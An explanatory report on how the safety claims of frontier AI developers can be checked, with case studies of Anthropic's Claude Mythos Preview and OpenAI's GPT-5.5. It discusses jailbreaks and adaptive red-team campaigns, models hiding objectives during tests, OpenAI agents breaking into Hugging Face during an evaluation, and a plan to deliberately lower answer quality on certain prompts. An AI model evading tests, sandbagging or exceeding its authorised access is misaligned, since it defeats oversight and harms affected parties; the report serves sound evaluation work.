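# Verifying the safety claims of frontier AI developers: product evidence, independent evaluation and government authority

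## Four kinds of support for an AI developer's safety claim

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Because the frontier keeps moving, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier model as one whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art.

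Frontier AI developers publish safety claims, which are statements about what their models can do, how dangerous the models are, and how well the protections around them work. Most of these claims are reassuring, but some are warnings, such as an announcement that a model is too dangerous for general release. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes descriptions from judgements, which often appear in the same sentence. For example, a developer might describe a test result, that its model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in a named test set, and judge from it that the model is safe enough to release. Governments and customers act on the judgement.

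Most safety claims reach the public in two kinds of document. A system card accompanies a new model and describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitoring meant to prevent misuse or misbehaviour). A risk report is a written argument that the risk from a developer's models is at a stated level. Risk reports are still new. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) covered only catastrophic harm from misaligned actions by the model Claude Opus 4. The company's August 2026 report was 186 pages long and, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), rated four separate threats.

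Readers of these documents can look for four kinds of support. *Product evidence* is what users and outside researchers learn by using a released model. *Primary evidence* is the records behind a claim: test results, logs, internal documents, and checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training). *Independent evaluation* is testing or review by a body that neither builds nor sells the model. *State authority* is a government's legal or practical power to set standards, compel disclosure, or delay or stop a release. It determines whether a developer has to produce evidence and what happens if the evidence is bad, but it does not show that a claim is true.

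This four-part scheme combines several proposals, though nobody has proposed it in exactly this form. Brundage, Avin and colleagues wrote the oldest of them, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), before ChatGPT, when AI companies were publishing ethics principles that outsiders had no means of holding them to. They asked for verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can make more or less likely. They compared AI with aviation, where passengers' trust in an aircraft rests on the laws, institutions and technical norms around it and owes little to the manufacturer's publicity about safety. They grouped the means of checking claims into institutions (such as outside audits and payments to people who find flaws), software (such as audit trails) and hardware (such as exact measurement of the computing power a project used). They cautioned that some important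 claims cannot be verified, and that even where verification works, public agencies still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

Later work helps distinguish the kinds of support. The 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues defines auditing as third-party verification with deep, secure access to non-public information, which presupposes a distinction between what the public can see and what is in the developer's records. Fathom, a group that promotes licensed private verifiers, asks in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that the builder, tester and standard-setter be three separate entities. Each of these can provide one kind of support, and the public's own experience with the product is the fourth.

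### Product evidence

Developers make more careful claims than "our safeguards stop serious misuse". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 states, "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1." A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model past its safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published two days later, describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor. Anthropic reports the outcome of a search and OpenAI makes a comparison, but neither gives a rate at which the safeguards fail.

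Anyone with an account can look for failures using questions of their own choosing. One reproducible jailbreak that yields dangerous instructions shows that the safeguards can fail, however many other tests found no failure. Kaur (2026) argues formally in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a reproduced harmful output settles whether the model can produce it under some method of asking, while a clean test does little to settle that question.

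Clean results can still give an upper bound on how often the safeguards fail. Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%, because any higher failure rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for large n gives p ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 1,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.3%, and a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million clean trials. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces bounds of this type to papers of 1934 and 1983, and cites work from 1993 for the observation that establishing very small failure rates takes very many trials.

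Whether 0.3% is good enough depends on the harm. It may be acceptable for rude answers, but three successful requests in a thousand for help with a biological weapon would be alarming. A model that passes all 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench, a widely used public set, has an upper bound of 0.57% on its failure rate. Kaur calculates that a model with a true failure rate of one in a thousand would pass every prompt 59% of the time. Such tests are still useful for detecting higher failure rates. If the true rate is 1%, 299 prompts keep the chance of a falsely clean result below 5%.

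The calculation also overstates the evidence from most real tests. Test writers produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one variant tends to refuse the others. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of 0.1 among them, the standard correction treats 1,000 prompts as about 290 independent ones, which raises the bound from 0.3% to roughly 1%. Someone also has to recognise a failure when it happens. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, guidance for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects in any trial that found none.

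The rule of three does not apply to determined attackers, because it assumes repeated random draws from a fixed pool of trials. Attackers look for phrasing that works, learn from each refusal and try again. If the safeguards fail on one phrasing in ten million, an ordinary user will probably never meet it, but an attacker needs to find it only once. Kaur therefore counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the answer to the last. If ten independent campaigns all fail, the 95% upper bound on the chance that another of the same kind succeeds is still about 26%. No amount of ordinary traffic can make up for having so few campaigns, because a clean result on one distribution of prompts puts no bound on harm under another unless something links the two.

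For a model that the public cannot use, n is zero. Developers may run a model only inside the company, or give selected customers a version with fewer restrictions. Mythos 5.1, for example, has the same weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards for vetted users. Developers also sometimes turn safeguards off on purpose. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI's production safeguards were off at the time as part of its testing procedure. Experience with the public product could not have shown what the agents would do without those safeguards.

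The developer also decides how the product behaves. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5, it disclosed on page 13 of the system card a plan to subtly lower the quality of answers to prompts that seemed aimed at building frontier language models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the outcry that followed. Under such a policy, a researcher could not have told from a poor answer whether the model lacked the skill or the company had lowered the answer's quality.

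### Primary evidence

The developer holds the records and chooses who sees them. Those records can settle questions that using the product cannot, most obviously whether the safeguards were running. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives an example. In May 2025 Anthropic first deployed models behind classifiers, automatic filters meant to block help with biological weapons, but for the next eleven months the filters did not run on its contractors' chats. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious item in the report. rud.is adds that the company had not noticed the gap earlier, and that it revised one of its chemical and biological risk ratings for the worse once it had. Someone testing the public product in those months could not have learned that another channel lacked the filters. The same report disclosed an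 internal model, Model 2, that Anthropic had no plans to release.

Records of misuse are another kind of support for a safety claim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas including cyberattacks and biological misuse. This is good evidence that the company's safeguards and investigators catch some misuse, but it cannot show what share they catch, because nobody knows how many operations went undetected.

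Other claims are about what would have happened. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said that after retrospective testing it believed the production safeguards of the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. To check that, an outsider would need the incident logs, the safeguards as they stood in July, and a way to run the safeguards against the logs, all of which OpenAI holds.

Developers choose which primary evidence to publish, and small omissions can make a figure useless. Kaur gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 held-out prompts had produced a response worse than a reference refusal. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but Anthropic did not report how many of these were worse than the refusal. Readers can therefore calculate the failure rate per prompt but not per response, which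 is the rate users experience. In nine such disclosures from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that had both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a rate of harm.

Some omissions are deliberate. Anthropic redacted passages of its 2025 pilot report that it judged would increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information, and it withheld an appendix from the public version of its February 2026 risk report. The concern about misuse is credible, because a test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon may contain the very knowledge it tests for. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that secrecy also protects the test, since a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass. He sees confidential computing as a way to run such tests without disclosing their contents. It uses hardware that lets an outsider run agreed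 code on private data and see only the result. Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined have demonstrated a version of it. Harack thinks it is adequate for commercial models but would not trust it against a determined great power.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, limit what authors can claim if they cannot show their material even to a confidential panel. These authors could still describe what they did, but could no longer use it to assert that a model is below a danger threshold. The rule covers only conference papers. Applied to system cards, it would affect many safety claims, since Vishwarupe and colleagues say developers almost never publish the protocol and threshold behind a statement such as "external testers found no meaningful help with weapons".

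### Independent evaluation

Evaluators control their methods and may control their conclusions, but the developer usually controls the rest. According to the 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days with Astra before release. SecureBio cut the scope of its work to fit, and then got four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

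A good evaluator adds skill. In Kaur's illustration, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against the model under test, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed list of prompts might need about 4,400 clean results to lower the odds as much. But somebody must have measured the 90% by running the campaign against a model known to have the dangerous capability. Developers routinely build such reference models but almost never report the result. An evaluator's failure to break the safeguards is therefore hard to weigh without help from the company whose claim is in question.

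In some cases, the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models from outside and found safety problems before release that developers then fixed. Both are government bodies, but they acted as evaluators in this work, and finding a fault gave them no power to hold the model back.

Limited access restricts what evaluators can conclude. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) observes that most third-party evaluations so far have not included access to developers' live internal systems. Those evaluators could not have seen that a filter was off for contractors. Behavioural tests cannot detect some properties even when evaluators have good access. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that a model which hides an objective during a test leaves the same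 record as a model without one. They cite research in which measurements of a model's internal activity caught 95–99% of deceptive responses, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. That research required the model's weights and internal activations, which verifiers do not get under current laws. Behavioural tests remain the right tool for the claim about misuse, which concerns what the model will do for an attacker.

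### State authority

A government can compel a developer to open its records, punish it for a false statement, or hold a model back, but whether it does so depends on the law. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). NPR reported in September that no law mandated third-party evaluations. The Illinois act is a partial exception, because it mandates an audit of compliance but leaves open whether anyone outside the company tests the model itself.

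Under the act, the auditor of the claim about misuse would check whether the developer followed the framework it wrote for managing catastrophic risks. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that these standards are the company's own. A developer could therefore fail the audit because it promised more than a competitor that passed.

Somebody also has to decide how much misuse is too much, which logs and tests can't settle. That decision affects how much testing is needed. In Kaur's example, a regulator considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse than a needless delay and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. The regulator should then want evidence strong enough to shift those odds a hundredfold. Distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from half that rate to this standard takes 915 prompts with no failures. For a failure rate of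 one in 10,000, it takes about 92,000.

A government can have the power to demand evidence and still lack the evidence it needs to check a safety claim. Seth and Sankarapu compared seven laws and policy instruments with the access that outside verifiers ordinarily get. In every case, that access was too limited to check every claim the instrument covers. A state can also block a model for reasons unrelated to safety, which is one argument for keeping its power separate from the findings about safety.

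### What separation can buy

The argument for keeping the four kinds of support separate is that it would reduce opacity, censorship and the concentration of market power. Each promised benefit is easier to test as a question. For opacity, the question is whether an outsider can discover that a safety claim is false without relying on the developer's word. For censorship, it is whether a company or an official who blocks a model, an answer or a finding must give reasons that somebody else can challenge. For market power, it is whether a small or new developer can pass the checks on the same terms as the largest companies, with no rival setting them.

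Several independent checks catch more faults than one, but they can also delay more sound models. Suppose three checks each miss a given fault 20% of the time. If they err independently, all three miss it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. To match that, a single body would need a miss rate one twenty-fifth as high as each check's. But if each check also independently raises a false alarm over 10% of sound models, and any one of them can hold up a release, the checks would delay about 27% of sound models unnecessarily. A large company can absorb the delay more easily than a small one.

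The assumption of independence usually fails. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all three checks rest on the same false data and therefore all miss the fault. The probability of a complete miss becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or about 10.7%, roughly thirteen times the 0.8% expected if the checks were independent. The eleven months without filters are an example of how this could happen. An evaluator who accepted the company's description of its filters without checking it would have repeated the error, as would an auditor who relied on the evaluator and an official who relied on the auditor.

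The figures are invented, but they illustrate why effort should go into reducing the chance that all the checks rely on the same false data. Halving each check's miss rate to 10% lowers the chance of a complete miss only from 10.7% to 10.1%. Keeping the checks as they are and cutting the chance of shared false data from 10% to 1% lowers the chance of a complete miss to 1.8%. An evaluator who samples the raw logs instead of relying on the developer's summary therefore improves the result more than a third reader of that summary would.

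## Claude Mythos Preview: a danger claim the public could not test

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said its researchers had used it to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers) in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

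Anthropic described three cases that maintainers had already fixed. For 27 years, a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had allowed an attacker to crash any machine running it. Another flaw, in the widely used video library FFmpeg, had existed for 16 years in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. In the Linux kernel, the model had combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to complete control of the machine.

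Anthropic still gave some organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Early access gave some of the largest technology companies a head start over smaller rivals. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access, and the project later added about 150 more, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It said it hoped to make models of this class generally available once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

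That took about two months. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes as a modest improvement over the preview on cyber benchmarks. The general public got Claude Fable 5, with heavy safeguards, and US restrictions on that model followed the same month. Until June, nobody without an invitation could test the claim, and afterwards the safeguards restricted ordinary users' access to the abilities in question.

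### What a count of findings leaves out

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published on the day of the announcement, explains the method Anthropic's researchers used. They gave the model a program's source code in an isolated environment and asked it to find a vulnerability. A second run of the model then filtered out trivial findings, and human contractors checked the most severe ones before anyone contacted the maintainers. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched, so publishing details would have put users at risk. The researchers acknowledged that withholding the details made some of their claims hard to verify.

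As a partial remedy, Anthropic published hashes of some unreleased findings. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a document. Nobody can work back from it to the text, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can confirm that it matches the fingerprint and therefore existed in April. As Carlini and colleagues noted, a hash proves nothing about the document's contents, and the file could be empty.

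Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, said the announcement lacked a false positive rate and a comparison with the tools security engineers already use. Anthropic had given some information on both. Its researchers had concentrated on memory errors, which an automatic checker can confirm, and reported that all 112 bugs an earlier Claude model had found in Firefox were genuine. Contractors had also reviewed 198 of the Mythos reports and given exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. But agreement on severity doesn't measure how many findings are false positives, and 198 reports chosen from the most severe findings are weak evidence about the thousands of others.

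The researchers compared Mythos mainly with Anthropic's older models. In one test they ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the crashes by severity from one to five. Mythos caused 595 crashes in the two mildest grades, compared with fewer than 300 for Claude Opus 4.6, the previous best. Mythos also reached the most severe grade, complete control of the program, ten times, while Opus 4.6 never did. This comparison is useful, but it doesn't show what a security team's existing scanners would have found in the same code.

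To see why Khlaaf's two figures matter, suppose a company announces 1,000 findings. Precision is the share of those findings that are real, exploitable flaws. At 90% precision, 900 are real and 100 are false alarms; at 10%, those numbers are reversed, but the announcement is the same. If each finding takes two hours to check, checking them all takes 2,000 hours in either case, or a little over two hours per real flaw at 90% precision and 20 hours at 10%. If the tools already in use would have found 800 of the 900 flaws for the same money, the new model has added 100.

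A scanner's measured accuracy also depends on what counts as a correct report. In November 2026 a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl, a file-transfer program found in phones, cars and televisions. Stenberg, who leads curl, writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that its maintainers judged five of these to be vulnerabilities and 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the last was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it described. So 91% of the reports identified real problems, but only 11% identified vulnerabilities. The scanner had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, and curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability. Anthropic does not say which model the service uses, so these results can't be attributed to Mythos in particular.

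Anthropic answered part of Khlaaf's question six weeks after the announcement. In its 22 May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company reported that Mythos had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 90.6% as real and 62.4% as real and severe. According to Anthropic's dashboard (2026), the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings from Mythos and other Claude models by 2 November and judged 94.2% of them valid.

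The share of real bugs stayed above 90% as the sample grew, which counts in Anthropic's favour. However, the definition of a real bug is generous. It includes bugs that somebody else had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because no attacker could normally reach the code. Anthropic also hired the firms. Anthropic itself calls the number of patches a more reliable indicator, though a slow one.

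The severity ratings did not hold up as well. At April's 89% agreement rate, reviewers would have confirmed about nine in ten of the severe ratings on real bugs, but the May figures work out at 69%. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's ratings with the maintainers' for findings in Anthropic's public ledger that had both. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3% that severely.

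In May, Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings and projected nearly 3,900 severe vulnerabilities. That projection depends on the 4,450 unchecked findings being confirmed as severe at the same rate as the checked ones. If only 40% of them were confirmed, the total would be about 2,900. That would still be a large number of serious flaws, but the difference is a good reason to publish the rate along with the count.

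Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also doubted the true positive rate because the ledger listed 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) weakens that objection by explaining that a finding can be withdrawn because an edit to its details gave it a new hash, which has nothing to do with whether the bug is real. His criticism of the bookkeeping had better support. The dashboard showed 421 patched findings when the ledger showed 202, and in November Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many of its reported findings were duplicates.

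### The AI Security Institute's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used its own tasks to test whether Mythos could carry out attacks, which even an accurate list of flaws doesn't establish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results for two kinds of task. One was a set of puzzles in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded on 73% of attempts at the expert level, where no model had completed a task before April 2025.

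The other was a pair of simulated networks. The first, called The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos failed to finish the second network, Cooling Tower, which represents industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is weak evidence of how it would handle the machinery.

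Ten attempts is a small sample, so three successes are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from 7% to 65%. The networks were also easier to attack than many real ones. They had no active defenders or defensive software, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the testers gave it access to the network at the start. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended business systems once somebody had given it access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI did not examine the thousands of findings.

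In May AISI published results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Shah wrote that the model appeared to have gained new capabilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has a less dramatic explanation. It says that Mythos Preview had two versions, an early internal checkpoint and a much stronger one, and that Glasswing's participants had the stronger one from 7 April. AISI's first results therefore seem to have understated the capabilities of the model that Anthropic's partners were already using.

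The mix-up also misled sceptics. Several had argued that Mythos was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was on general sale and had caused no catastrophe. According to Epoch AI, some of the scores behind that comparison came from the early checkpoint, and others from benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measured the ability to build exploits (working attacks on a known flaw). On this combined measure, the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a margin of error from 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Nobody outside Anthropic could have identified the mix-up in April, because only the company knew which version had produced each score.

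### Smaller models and the same flaws

Restricting access to Mythos would achieve little if models that anyone can download could do the same work. Aisle, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, tested this within days of the announcement. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, isolated the functions containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave them, with some background, to small, cheap models. All eight models recognised a serious flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One model worked out the whole problem, another got most of it, and a third wrongly judged the code secure.

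Fort, Aisle's founder, said this did not show small models finding such flaws unaided. Aisle had picked the right function out of millions of lines of code for them, which is a large part of the job. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a former penetration tester on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the OpenBSD prompt hinted at where the error was.

A reader, Chase Brower, objected that one of the small models still reported a vulnerability when given the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. Fort then ran six models three times on each version and published the results as an update. All 18 runs on the faulty code correctly reported a vulnerability, but 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code also reported one.

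A scanner like that is nearly useless on a large program, because almost all of the code is sound. If 100 of a program's 100,000 functions were flawed, a model that caught every flaw but also flagged two-thirds of the sound functions would produce 100 real reports and about 66,600 false ones. The false-alarm rate should be lower on ordinary code, because code that closely resembles a known flaw is an unusually hard test. But even a 1% rate would produce 999 false alarms, and only about 9% of the reports would be real. Khlaaf's question about false positives therefore applies at least as strongly to Anthropic's critics.

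Fort answered that the filtering belongs in the system around the model. In Fort's follow-up, *System Over Model*, a simple program passed every file to a cheap model, prompted it for possible flaws and then had it argue against its own findings over several rounds. Given the whole FreeBSD file, the best small model found the flaw in three of three runs and never flagged the repaired version. Aisle then scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel, some 35,000 files. Hundreds of findings survived the filter, and the company examined the top 30 or 40 more closely and reported several. All of this cost less than $100, and FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed some of the reported findings as real bugs.

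Other trials had mixed results. The security company Semgrep gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files that contained the two flaws and asked for vulnerabilities. According to the Effective Altruism Forum essay, none of the models identified either flaw. Clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* reports that when an independent researcher reran Aisle's program on about 50 files, a small local model found the FreeBSD flaw, but the finding was hard to pick out among many false positives. These trials suggest that cheap models could find at least one of Anthropic's showcase flaws if skilled people built the right system around them. They do not show that anyone could have done it with a one-line request, which is roughly what Anthropic's researchers gave Mythos. Aisle also did not have the small models build and run a working attack.

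### What maintainers received

Maintainers are better placed than either Anthropic or Aisle to judge a bug report, since they know the code and have to fix it. Among maintainers, Mozilla provided the most information. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its announcement that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos had identified. Opus 4.6 had led to 22 such fixes two releases earlier. Mozilla's engineers are unlikely to have fixed flaws that did not exist, so this is strong evidence that the findings were real. It is weaker evidence of how much better Mythos was than Opus 4.6, because Mozilla was working with Anthropic and had expanded its search in the meantime.

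At curl the result was nearly the opposite. Anthropic offered leading open-source developers access through the Linux Foundation, and Stenberg signed the contract but never received access. Someone who had it ran a scan for him instead and sent him the report on 6 May. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *curl up 2026 summary* that after some hours of study the curl team confirmed only one, of low severity. Three of the others were false positives and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with barely any false positives. Earlier AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, though they had got to the easy bugs first. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was significantly better, and he called the hype "primarily marketing".

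The Mythos scan found one vulnerability in curl but missed a good deal. Stenberg expected about thirty published vulnerabilities for the first half of 2026, and by November the year's confirmed total had reached 81. Some fifty more flaws came to light in the months after the scan, as people kept looking with many kinds of AI tools. Some may have been in new code, and as of late May the recent ones were all of low or medium severity. Defenders of Mythos replied that curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so there was little left to find. That sounded reasonable in May, but the later discoveries make it hard to argue.

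The volume of reports burdened maintainers. By late May curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg wrote that his wife had begun to worry about his working hours. Anthropic acknowledged that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. At that point, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 severe bugs Anthropic had reported.

The security expert Bruce Schneier found such numbers suspicious, objecting in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it on the details. Low patching figures don't prove that the findings were bad. In May, most of the 90 days that Anthropic allows maintainers still remained, and a severe bug took two weeks to patch on average. But by November, when many of those deadlines had passed, maintainers had patched only 629 of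 the 5,087 findings reported to them, about 12%. New reports kept arriving and volunteers have limited time, but many of the bugs probably also did not seem urgent to the maintainers.

Data from larger organisations point the other way. Epoch AI found that reports of severe vulnerabilities across 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. It cautioned that Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search for flaws, and that older models with the same budget might have found many of the same ones. The clearer gain was fewer false positives. Cloudflare had noticed this too, and its team considered the model's rate better than that of human testers.

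### Prudence or marketing

Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". His authority is not enough to support the remark, but there is a better argument for it. A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also claiming that it is the most powerful of its kind, and the company faces little risk of contradiction if it decides who may use the product. The people best able to comment are partners who have received early access and free credits and would like to keep the access. The restricted model was also an expensive product with a waiting list, and participants were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once the credits ran out.

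The commentators Gary Marcus and Cal Newport drew on Aisle's experiment to make the sceptical case, as did Schneier. Aisle had a commercial interest too, because it competes for the same customers, and according to the Effective Altruism Forum essay Schneier is an adviser to the company. Much of the public discussion also claimed more than Fort had, treating a test on isolated functions as proof that small models could do what Mythos did.

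The case for prudence is that, if the claim is true, releasing the model would give attackers a tool for exploiting unpatched flaws, and withdrawing it later would not take back what they had learned. Patching one severe bug takes about two weeks, so even a short head start helps defenders. Holding the model back also cost Anthropic money, because for nine weeks the company kept its best model off the general market while giving away usage of it. A responsible researcher with thousands of unpatched flaws would also refuse to publish the details, as Anthropic did, although this was the behaviour that looked most like marketing.

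The sceptics mostly attacked the claim about finding flaws, but Anthropic's researchers write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) that they worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. That part of the claim has held up best, with support from AISI's tests and Epoch AI's index. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Mythos reached the highest grade of attack on 16 to 18 of them, compared with one or two for GPT-5.5. Anthropic helped fund that benchmark, so AISI's independent result is the more valuable of the two.

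Later evidence on discovery gives the sceptics more support. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts three published FreeBSD vulnerabilities each for Aisle and Anthropic in one release cycle, and five to one in Aisle's favour in an April release of OpenSSL, the encryption software behind much of the web. A competitor chose these examples, and they compare whole companies without controlling for effort or money. But the credits are public, and they fit Stenberg's and Epoch AI's conclusion that other models and tools were already good at finding flaws before Mythos.

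The public release in June could not show whether the danger claim was true. If no wave of attacks followed, the danger could have been exaggerated, the safeguards could have worked, or defenders could have used the two months well. Most of what outsiders have learned since came from bug reports and patches, which take months to accumulate. Software maintainers and Anthropic's partners produced these, rather than users of the public model.

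The decision to withhold the model looks defensible on balance, because it could complete a simulated takeover of a corporate network on its own, which no earlier model had done, and its developer lacked safeguards. The announcement could have conveyed the danger better. It led with the number of flaws found, but the claim that the model could exploit them was more worrying and better supported. Anthropic could also have published more in April without revealing anything about where the unpatched flaws were: how many reports its contractors had rejected, and what an older model and a standard scanner found in the same code on the same budget.

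## GPT-5.5: a government tester without power over the release

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic announced that it would keep Mythos Preview off the market. The two models scored similarly on the British government's hacking tests, but OpenAI offered its model to the general public and relied on safeguards to stop misuse. AISI, which ran the tests, defeated one version of the safeguards before the release but was unable to check the version that OpenAI shipped.

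### What the government testers do

AISI started in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It has roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* in The Indian Express. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce and will receive about $10 million this year.

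Both bodies test models before release. In a capability test, they measure what a model could do for an attacker. Developers often supply a version with weakened safeguards for this, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. In a safeguard test, experts try to break the protections that the public version will have. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* puts light automated tests at a few days and the most thorough work with human experts at several weeks, and describes tight deadlines before a release as a key challenge.

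Developers take part voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) pointed out that the full text was private and that the announcement named no consequences for a company that ignored the results. CAISI has since renegotiated its agreements, and in May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that are still unreleased. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* lists "voluntary product improvements" among the aims.

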